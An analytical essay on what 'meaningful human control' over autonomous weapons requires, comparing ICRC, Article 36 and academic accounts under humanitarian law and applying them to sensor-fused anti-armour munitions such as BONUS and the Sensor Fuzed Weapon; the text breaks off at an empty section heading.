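# Meaningful human control over weapons systems, tested on sensor-fused and semi-autonomous weapons

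## Weapons that choose targets by sensor, and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. At The Hague in 1907, governments agreed limits on an early example, the naval contact mine, which explodes when a hull strikes it. Since then, sensors have become able to pick out many more kinds of object, and weapons can search far larger areas for them. Governments, soldiers and campaigners now disagree about how much of an attack a person must decide. Many of them want a rule of "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people, not machines, govern each use of force. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, repeated its call for binding rules to preserve such control, as the legal news service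 Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Aiming at a place and aiming at a pattern

A gunner who fires an artillery shell chooses where and when it should strike, believing that the enemy is there. Even if the intelligence is wrong or the shell drifts, a person has made that choice, and the shell needs no description of the enemy to work. In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, Richard Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when" and contrasts it with applying force to a "what". A person activates a weapon of the "what" kind in some area for some period. Its sensors take readings, a mechanism or processor compares them with a stored pattern, and the weapon fires if they match. Nobody checks the readings first or sets the exact time and place of the strike.

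The stored pattern is called the target profile. In a landmine it can be a weight. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that goes off under more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg. Some torpedoes respond to the sound of a ship, and some missile defences to a radar return. Certain sensor-fused munitions respond to the heat and shape of a vehicle. Each of their warheads scans the ground and fires only if its sensors find a matching target. Armed forces value the method because it lets them hit targets whose precise position they do not know, that move too fast for a person to aim at, or that have not yet arrived.

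A weapon can carry a sensor without belonging to this group. If an operator picks out a tank and the missile's seeker follows it, the sensor is only correcting the aim at a target the operator chose. The harder cases are missiles whose seekers begin searching for a target only after launch, because the operator has to make sure that nothing but the intended target will be in the seeker's view.

A profile can only approximate the targets its designers intended. A mine built to kill soldiers also goes off under a child or a cow. A narrower profile makes such mistakes rarer but misses real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it, while a broader one leaves more of the burden on whoever decides where to use the weapon. Article 36 considers a munition that responds to engine heat in general. Suppose it can fire once, over an area holding three armoured vehicles and nine civilian trucks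 with their engines running, and is equally likely to come across any of them. It has a one in four chance of hitting armour, and if it hits a truck instead, it has not malfunctioned. Commanders cannot make this estimate unless they know that trucks match the profile, and they will not learn that from testers who try the sensor only against tanks and then report that it attacks tanks. Article 36 wants new law on these weapons, but this part of its argument is about how the weapons work and holds whether or not one supports the campaign.

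### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention, where engaging a target means applying force to it. "Without human intervention" refers to the time after a person has activated the weapon. From then on, information from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound, triggers a strike when it matches a generalised target profile. The user does not choose the particular object that sets the weapon off, and probably will not know which one it is, or exactly when and where the strike will come.

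Such a weapon can be simple or sophisticated, with or without artificial intelligence. The ICRC's existing examples include mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions (weapons that fly over an area searching for a target and destroy themselves in striking it), the close-in guns and missiles that protect ships, and the systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. The definition excludes software that only advises a commander and weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that somebody has already defined.

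In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what is new about the weapons people fear. Article 36, by contrast, holds that the hazard comes from using a coded target and striking at an unknown time and place, and that old weapons present this hazard as well as future ones.

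The disagreement matters less than it first appears, because a weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without being unacceptable. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who watches and can step in. Mines are the main exception, because armies used them with far less restraint. Most governments agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines.

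### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. In Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, a human is in the loop if a person has decided which individual target or specific group of targets the weapon will strike. A human is on the loop if the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can monitor and halt such a weapon, the human is out of the loop.

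These labels are useful shorthand, but they do not settle who controls an attack, partly because a supervisor may have too little time to intervene. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that a person supervises, most of them built to stop missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. They conceded that a supervisor who is on the loop throughout may still be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, and may only manage to switch the system off before the next one.

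Whether a sensor-fused weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how finely one describes the target. Scharre and Horowitz place the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters many sensor-fused warheads, among weapons with a human in the loop. The crew must know of a particular group of tanks before dropping it, since the warheads cannot roam in search of others. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous because, after activation, a sensor and a target profile determine which vehicle they hit. Both descriptions are correct. Whether it is enough for a person to choose the group but not the individual vehicle is a question of law and responsibility, which the term "human in the loop" does not settle.

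The task a machine performs also matters. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a landmine both run on a simple mechanical switch with no human in the loop, but only the landmine raises concern. Whether a human counts as "in the loop" can also depend more on how people use a weapon than on how it works. Their example is an air-to-air missile whose seeker switches on in mid-flight and accepts any aircraft that fits its parameters. The pilot, who may have seen the enemy only as data on a screen, keeps control by firing at a time and in a direction that leave only the intended aircraft in the seeker's view. A pilot who fired the same missile carelessly would have far less control.

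### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, including whom and what a force may attack. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. These rules do not mention autonomy, and they apply to sensor-triggered weapons as they do to any other weapon.

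Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at that time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank meets that test almost anywhere, but a farm truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front meets it only during that use. A crew that bombs the truck a week later, back on the farm, has attacked a civilian object. The ICRC infers that target profiles suit some targets much better than others. A weapon tuned to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to respond to a merchant ship, but one tuned to the utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to profile, because a soldier who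 is wounded or surrendering gains protection within seconds, and there is no agreed gesture of surrender for a sensor to detect.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a force may not destroy a single parked supply truck with a bomb that will also bring down a crowded apartment block. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the strike happens, which the user of a sensor-triggered weapon may not know. Not knowing this matters somewhat less when the strikes are part of one operation. On the ICRC's reading, a force that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system may weigh the advantage of each strike in the light of that assault. Strikes with no such connection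 need separate justification.

Article 57 of the protocol requires a force to take precautions in attack, which means checking whether it is about to break those rules and sparing civilians as far as it can. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics to limit civilian harm. They must give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. For example, a battery commander complies with Article 57 by waiting for a drone to make a second pass over a column and holding fire when it shows a school bus among the vehicles.

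The duty to call off an attack is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can recall. The ICRC argues that choosing such a weapon is no excuse, and that the law may require a force to use one that lets a person intervene if this is feasible and would reduce the harm. It also does not accept that a self-deactivation device, or a sensor that screens targets, fulfils the duty for the commander. Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not human judgement, and think a machine might one day do that analysis as well as a person or better. The wording somewhat favours the ICRC, since it places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. But it does not settle how far they may rely on a sensor they have good reason to trust.

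Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an anti-tank munition, for instance, would ask whether its heat sensor also responds to buses in the places where the army expects to fight. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if later software changes which objects it strikes. However, each state conducts its own reviews, and the campaigning organisation Article 36, which takes its name from the provision, notes that they test a weapon only against existing rules. Governments that interpret those rules differently can therefore approve different weapons.

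The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are mostly framed in terms of "attacks", and it is not obvious whether an attack of this sort begins when a person activates the weapon or only when the sensor finds a match, perhaps hours later. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. It holds that each engagement of a person or object is an attack, and that it begins at activation because that is the last point at which a person can be sure of judging the attack. In support, it cites the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment somebody lays the mine.

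Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for changes that person could reasonably foresee. A careful officer can do this for a munition that scans one field for a few seconds, but it may be impossible for a weapon that circles for hours above a road that refugees may be using by the afternoon.

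Precautions in attack differ from the precautionary principle, despite the similar name. Article 57 is existing law and binds people in a war, attack by attack. A commander takes a precaution in attack by, for example, delaying a strike to check for civilians. The precautionary principle is a principle of public policy, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. A government can apply it by backing limits on a weapon before anyone can show how much harm the weapon will do, even in peacetime and even if no army has yet fired it.

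Governments have discussed such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the treaty bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, of which there are five so far, and allows its parties to negotiate more. It has 128 parties, and any decision needs the consent of all of them, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

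## What meaningful human control requires

### A phrase from a paper on British policy

The law on attacks sets out what commanders must judge before they strike, but not how much of the attack a person has to decide. The British government gave different impressions of its view on this. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence imagined an aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules on attacks. In March 2013, however, Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control".

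Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a paper on UK policy, set the two statements side by side and called on the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It argued that a bare promise of human control was not enough, because a person sets some limits on every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It listed three requirements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

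Article 36 acknowledged that some weapons already in service struck when sensor readings matched target indicators, such as anti-missile systems on ships and certain sensor-fused weapons. Defenders of these weapons usually argue that the operator understands the sensor and controls where, or for how long, it works. Article 36 objected that the ministry had given no guidance on how specific the indicators must be, or how tightly the area and time must be limited. It feared that without such guidance, each new weapon would leave the operator with slightly less control.

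*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme by May 2014, when governments held their first CCW talks on autonomous weapons. Many governments endorsed it but did not agree on what it required.

### Four elements of control

The most detailed early account of what meaningful human control requires is Roff and Moyes's (2016) briefing paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not exercising substantive control. Adding a person to the process is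 therefore not enough to meet the requirement.

They argue that meaningful human control instead requires a sufficient amount of four things. They offer these as working tools rather than a complete definition, and leave how much is sufficient to political negotiation.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and when it does, it fails gradually rather than catastrophically. The operators of a transparent weapon, including ordinary soldiers, can understand its goals and limits and find out afterwards why it acted as it did. Predictability is harder because it depends only partly on the machine. An anti-vehicle mine can be highly reliable, exploding nearly every time something heavy enough crosses it, while the soldiers who laid it have no idea what will cross. In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a background paper for the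 same meeting, Article 36 concluded that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of operation always means less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change after the attack has begun. Complexity matters too, so an officer may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place. The outcome includes whatever the commander wants to avoid. The user needs to know everything that matches the weapon's target profile, including unintended targets, and how the weapon applies force, since a heavy explosive charge that throws fragments over a wide radius endangers more bystanders than a single narrow projectile. Much of this information reaches the commander through other people and machines, which Roff and Moyes warn can cause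 over-confidence in the systems that supply it.

Human judgement and action must be timely. A person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision still holds. A drone image of an empty road may justify an attack at noon but be out of date by evening. Roff and Moyes also ask for a means of timely intervention, which may come from a person, a process or another system. "Timely" here may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the weapon and the harm it could do. Article 36's background paper links the need for intervention to systems that may operate over a longer period. This implies that a munition that operates for only seconds might be under meaningful human control without any means of recall, provided the other elements are strong.

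The last element is accountability. People should know in advance that they will face consequences, and these should apply to the organisations that built the weapon and supplied the information as well as to the person who fired. Roff and Moyes point out that the law already connects responsibility with control: commanders answer for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates. If lawyers treat autonomous weapons as tools rather than agents, they can use these rules to hold users responsible.

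Human control may make it easier to find the person responsible for unlawful harm without guaranteeing that a court could convict anyone. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested and largely predictable weapon, which then does something unforeseen and kills civilians. Investigators can identify the person who was in control, but international criminal law requires wilful conduct, and nobody acted wilfully. Crootof proposes filling this gap with a separate system of liability for "war torts", under which victims could receive compensation.

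### Other accounts of the same idea

Horowitz and Scharre start from how soldiers use weapons today and identify three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. As an example of control that is not meaningful, they describe a person in a closed room who presses a button, which fires a weapon, whenever a light bulb comes on. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on information from machines, but the pilot interprets it in light of the wider situation and judges whether the shot is justified.

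On this account, a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under control if trained operators understand how it will behave and where it fails. No single person needs to know everything about the attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff officers and lawyers who approved it, and each of them is responsible for part of the decision. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposes a much stricter standard. It would require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reject this standard because no army has ever fought that way, and they point out that even a stone from a sling could not be called back.

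They go further and say that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies now use without controversy. This keeps the idea realistic, but it also makes existing practice the measure of what is acceptable. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most governments decided they should not. Roff and Moyes are more careful and list how much authority current practice should have as an open question.

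*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more abstract account, drawn from the philosophical debate on free will about what kind of control a person needs to be responsible for an act. It sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under "tracing", what the system does must be traceable to at least one designer or user with a proper moral understanding of it. Researchers have since applied the account to medicine, in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, and to transport, in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. The latter explains that tracking differs from the engineer's idea of control because it depends more on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the reasons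 change than on a causal link between operator and machine.

Sensor-triggered weapons do not easily meet the tracking condition. Suppose a munition is searching for hot, tank-shaped objects when the crew of one tank climbs out to surrender. The commander now has a strong reason to hold fire, but the tank is still hot and the munition strikes it. Such a weapon can respond to human reasons only indirectly, when someone has chosen a place and period of use in which heat and shape are a good substitute for those reasons. Assessing tracking therefore means looking at that choice rather than at the machine.

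In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court could hold criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions over life, limb and property. In their view, compensation of the kind Crootof favours would not provide the accountability required by the second role, because a state that pays damages has not punished the individual who committed a crime.

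People can be a useful fail-safe even if they make more errors than machines on average. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite experiments in which testers deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into identifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A soldier would be unlikely to make either mistake. A weapon could have a lower overall error rate than soldiers and still make some disastrous errors that a person at the scene would have prevented.

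Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. The Dutch government has held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan the operation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too loose for weapons that keep searching long after planning ends. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict, because it would include rocket defences that hardly anyone objects to. They propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, with special concern for loitering, swarming and learned behaviour. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

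| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | By agreed exception: targets that planners chose in advance, or attacks on people in places such as deserts or the high seas where no civilians are present |
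| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can overrule it | By agreed exception: purely defensive weapons that strike only objects |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks alone, within goals that people set beforehand | Nowhere, unless the limits of space and time are so tight that the choice of target still reliably traces back to a person |

The two highest levels of control are the default. A government that wanted less control would need other governments to agree to a specific exception, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the autonomy. The escape clause at level 5 matters a great deal for sensor-fused munitions, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not quantify it in metres or seconds.

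### A missile on which the accounts disagree

Brimstone is a British anti-vehicle missile. In one mode, the operator picks out the target with a laser. In another, the operator marks out an area, known as a "kill box", and the missile searches it and attacks what its seeker recognises.

Amoroso and Tamburrini first consider a salvo of missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. If the operator has identified a particular line of tanks, they see no difficulty, even though nobody has assigned each missile to a tank, because the operator has decided to destroy those tanks. With the kill box, the operator believes that there are valid targets inside but has not identified them. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "missing link" here and conclude that the missile in effect makes the targeting decision. They call this a borderline case but would not include it among the agreed exceptions.

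Horowitz and Scharre's three components lead to a different result. Suppose an officer has trained with the missile, knows what its seeker will accept, and has fresh reconnaissance that shows only an armoured column in the box. By their standard the officer has control, because the decision is conscious and informed, with enough information to judge that it is lawful. On Roff and Moyes's account, whether the officer has control would depend on the size of the box, the age of the reconnaissance and the traffic on nearby roads.

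Amoroso and Tamburrini support their stricter view by recalling that an early version of Brimstone had only the autonomous mode. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit that mode, so the Royal Air Force had to order an urgent modification that let a person select the target by laser. This is good evidence that the users found the mode unacceptable in that campaign, but weaker evidence that they would reject it everywhere, since attacking a tank column in open desert is a different problem from attacking fighters who live among civilians. The underlying disagreement is about whether a person has to choose the specific object to attack, or may choose a place and time in which only the right objects are present.

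### How much counts as one attack

Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, but it is hard to tell where one attack ends when a weapon can strike many times. The ICRC uses the smallest unit, counting each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation.

The user must therefore assess "all possible strikes" in advance. The ICRC would consider it an indiscriminate attack to use a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger it, or to activate the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. This means a commander who lacks that knowledge has broken the law even if the weapon happens to hit only lawful targets.

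The ICRC adds that nobody can carry out such an assessment without strict limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. The number matters because the risk of hitting civilians grows with each strike. If each strike has an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, a weapon that strikes thirty times has about a 45 per cent chance of hitting at least one.

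On a rival reading, everything the weapon does after activation is a single attack. The ICRC describes this reading and reports that views differ, but names no one who holds it. It has some appeal because commanders ordinarily plan an artillery barrage as one action and do not assess the legality of each shell. But it causes trouble when the strikes are far apart. A weapon might search a province for ten rocket launchers, one of them beside a clinic. If the whole search is one attack, the gain from destroying the nine launchers in open country may seem to outweigh the deaths at the clinic. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has to justify the one beside the clinic or draw the search area to exclude it.

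Ten governments, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage of an attack should be assessed for the attack "as a whole". These declarations support the single-attack reading less than they might seem to, because they concern only the advantage side of proportionality and do not settle which strikes count as one attack. The ICRC itself accepts that strikes with a common objective may share an advantage, as long as the attack is a finite event with defined limits. A force still may not direct a strike at a bus full of civilians, whatever success it has elsewhere.

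Article 36 and Roff and Moyes take a position between these. They allow one attack to include several applications of force against several objects, so a group of tanks can be the target of a single attack. But they limit an attack to the tactical level, the lowest at which somebody must make a legal judgement, and a person must make a new legal judgement before the weapon moves on to another attack. A general's approval of the campaign does not count as that judgement. Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled how close together the objects must be or how long one attack may last.

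Supporters of a limit also worry that as weapons become able to search more widely, lawyers may stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever the weapon does. Commanders could then comply with every rule while making fewer and fewer judgments themselves. Article 36 observes that national weapons reviews offer no protection against this, because the weapon's capabilities would loosen the test that reviewers apply to it. This is still a prediction, but it is plausible because the law sets no maximum distance or duration for an attack.

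The choice between these readings hardly matters for a munition that scans one field for a few seconds, because the commander has to consider the same vehicles under every reading, but it matters greatly for a weapon that searches several valleys for hours. For such a weapon, the ICRC's reading is the easiest to apply because it does not require anyone to decide where an operation ends. Oddly, though, it also means that an attack on a vehicle can begin before the vehicle has entered the area.

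### Whether the idea is too vague to be useful

Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" would become an "empty platitude" that only appears to resolve the problem. Crootof illustrates this risk with three imaginary states that could all sign the same declaration. The first thinks a person must approve every action of the weapon, the second thinks it is enough that a person can veto its actions, and the third thinks the original programming is enough human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still calls the concept relatively vague and contested in law.

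Article 36 responds that every alternative to "meaningful" is just as unclear until governments define it, including "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and the phrase in United States policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "meaningful" was always intended as a placeholder for a definition.

Crootof does not consider "meaningful human control" an empty term, and she thinks its imprecision is partly useful because governments can often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content through practice. The law of war already contains such standards, including the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause superfluous injury. These bans settle the extreme cases but leave room for argument about the rest. For example, when campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that mines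 that switch themselves off were not.

Even under the loosest serious definition, a person who presses a button when a light comes on does not have meaningful human control, and neither does a commander who does not know what will trigger the weapon. The definition does not settle whether using a weapon in a kill box meets the standard. This makes the idea incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being empty. But the cases it leaves open include many of the weapons that armies use.

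Crootof worries more about a strict definition of meaningful human control than a vague one. When a commander must choose between a precision-guided munition and a crewed bomber, the munition is often safer for the attacker's troops and for civilians, because its accuracy allows less force. A rule on human control that favoured the bomber would lead to deaths that the rule was meant to prevent. Crootof therefore wants distinction, proportionality and precautions to serve as minimum standards, so that no interpretation of human control may put soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

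This is a convincing objection to the demand for full awareness and a means of aborting every attack. It has less force against Roff and Moyes, who ask for sufficient information and do not object to a guided missile aimed at a target that a person chose. The floor also depends on existing law staying as it is. If the meaning of "attack" can widen in the way Article 36 fears, a weapon could formally comply with all three rules while its user knew very little about the individual strikes.

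### Control or command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), Australian researchers on military robots, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control is the wrong ideal, because it presupposes close human supervision of a machine with little autonomy. They take the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt but base it instead on the military practice of mission command. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to get there. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines for two practical reasons: an enemy can jam the link that constant supervision depends on, and waiting for human approval wastes the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

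In their worked example, a fictional rescue, an uncrewed vehicle offers a commander three routes for carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment before speed, and instructs the vehicle to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway because this serves the commander's broader purpose. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

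The example makes a good case for delegation in a rescue, where a wrong decision by the vehicle mainly causes delay or exposure, but it applies poorly to attacks. If the machine had been a weapon with orders to search one valley, and had entered the next one because its link was down and the enemy seemed to have moved there, it would have enlarged its own attack when nobody could check the result. Article 36 had rejected this ten years earlier, arguing that a machine cannot set its own military objective without human authorisation.

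Mission command also depends on qualities of the subordinate. A lieutenant who receives a broad order is personally bound by the law, can refuse to fire on a bus, and may go to prison for firing on it. A weapon has no such duties, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the mutual trust that mission command depends on does not apply to machines. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want a court to be able to try an individual, and unit accountability does little to identify one.

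The two ideas differ less than they seem to. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, whereas Horowitz and Scharre accept that a person can exercise it entirely before launch, by knowing the weapon and choosing when and where to use it. A commander's intent with firm boundaries is a form of control in that wider sense. Hepworth and colleagues do establish that live supervision is fragile in war, so control has to depend more on the decisions people make before activation.

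### Five questions for each weapon

The published accounts differ over thresholds but use the same facts about a weapon and its use. In a 2016 statement that Crootof quotes, the ICRC listed the task, the targets, the environment, the space and time of operation, human oversight and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Most of these also appear among Roff and Moyes's elements and in Amoroso and Tamburrini's what, where and how. The questions below organize these criteria so that they can be applied to any weapon, and add no new ones.

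1. **What can trigger a strike?** The answer has to cover everything that matches the target profile, including objects the designers never meant to hit.
2. **Over what area, and for how long, can the weapon strike?** These limits determine how many objects could come within reach of its sensors, and how much could change after activation.
3. **What does the user know about the place?** Here the age of the information matters as much as its detail, and so does the presence of civilians or of anything that resembles the target.
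4. **Can the user predict what the weapon will do there?** Good results on a test range are not enough if the ground, the weather or the enemy's countermeasures are different.
5. **Can anyone stop it?** A switch counts only if somebody has the information, the time and the authority to use it before the strike. If nobody can stop the weapon, the answers to the other four questions have to be correspondingly stronger.

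## Sensor-fused anti-armour munitions: what the person decides and what the warhead decides

### From the order to the strike

The five questions are easiest to try out on a weapon that searches for only a few seconds. Suppose a drone crew reports six tanks beside a wood, 25 km from an artillery battery. Ordinary shells rarely destroy a tank unless they land on or very near it, so the battery commander orders a few rounds of 155 BONUS, a shell that carries two sensor-fused submunitions. The Swedish arm of BAE Systems makes BONUS with the French company Nexter. BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition* lists Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States among the countries that hold it. By June 2025 Sweden had placed its third order since 2017, according to ASDNews' *BAE Systems secures contract with Swedish Armed Forces* (2025).

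The commander chooses the type of shell, the number of rounds, the target area and when to fire. The gunners activate the weapon by firing it, because no later step needs a person. According to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), a report for the consultancy Armament Research Services, the shell then releases its two submunitions high above the target area. Each one spins as it falls, and its sensor traces a shrinking circle on the ground.

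According to *155 BONUS* (2002), a presentation by the maker, the search begins at a height of 175 m with a circle 200 m across. BAE Systems gives a falling speed of 45 m per second, so the search lasts just under four seconds. The circle closes in by less than two metres with each turn, so the sensor passes over almost any vehicle inside it.

In the Mark II version of the shell, the submunition checks an object's heat and three-dimensional shape, which it measures with a laser, against a stored profile. Anything too high, too low or too wide counts as a non-target, however warm it is. If both readings fit, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the roof of the vehicle, where armour is usually thinnest. The ICRC objects to calling this a "decision" by the weapon, because the decision to attack is always a human one. The warhead "decides" only in the sense that its readings determine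 which vehicle it hits, if any.

If the submunition finds no matching target, it destroys itself after a set time or when it reaches the ground. If that fails, a separate feature is meant to disable it. An ordinary shell explodes wherever it lands, whether or not the enemy is still there. But self-destruction is also an explosion, and it could injure or kill anyone underneath. Jenzen-Jones leaves open whether the warhead still fires its slug when it destroys itself, and what happens if the warhead is pointing away from the target area at the time.

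### Forty selections from one release

The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, formerly made by Textron, repeats this process with up to forty warheads per bomb. Each bomb releases ten submunitions, and each of those releases four warheads. The crew makes one decision, to drop the bomb, and each warhead then searches its own patch of ground with heat and laser sensors. By the ICRC's way of counting, one release can therefore amount to forty attacks.

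A warhead that finds no target destroys itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 m above the ground. If self-destruction fails, the battery is designed to run down within minutes and leave the warhead inert. Jenzen-Jones adds that although each warhead is meant to engage a single vehicle, it also throws smaller fragments that can hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby. The crew therefore has to consider who may be near any vehicle that could match the target profile, as well as the vehicles themselves.

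Using more warheads increases the risk to a civilian vehicle that happens to fit the profile. Suppose six tanks and one such vehicle, a truck, are parked in the search area. A single warhead that is equally likely to find any of the seven would hit the truck about one time in seven. If forty warheads search the same ground, one will very probably pass over the truck. The tanks then no longer protect the truck by drawing fire, and its safety depends almost entirely on how well the profile excludes it. The number of warheads also counts against the bomb under the cluster munitions treaty.

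### Telling a tank from a truck

Heat alone is a poor way to recognise a tank, because a delivery truck that has just climbed a hill is warm and a tank that has stood under trees all night may not be. The first version of BONUS had only heat sensors, and the second added a laser. Early Russian submunitions used one kind of infrared sensor, and later ones added a second infrared band and then radar. The German SMArt 155 shell combines infrared with radar. A second type of sensor helps because an object that resembles a tank in one respect often differs from it in another. For example, a warm truck may be too tall, and a boulder of the right size will probably be too cold.

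Jenzen-Jones reports that recent models distinguish military from civilian vehicles better than the older ones still in service, which have only a limited ability to do so. Elsewhere in the report, this limitation applies to "most extant examples". Both statements rest on a 2009 publication, so they are weak evidence about shells made since then, but they are a good reason for caution with old stocks.

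Armies have their own financial reason to want a narrow target profile. A 2002 memo to the US defence secretary estimated the price of one BONUS shell at $25,000 to $35,000, which makes it too expensive to waste on a farm truck. This incentive is limited because enemy supply trucks are also worth hitting, and some sensor-fused munitions may be intended for unarmoured vehicles or even people.

Better sensors would not prevent every mistake, because some protected vehicles look like targets. Armies build ambulances on the same chassis as troop carriers. The law protects the ambulance, but the red cross painted on its side does not change the vehicle's heat or shape.

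### Area multiplied by time

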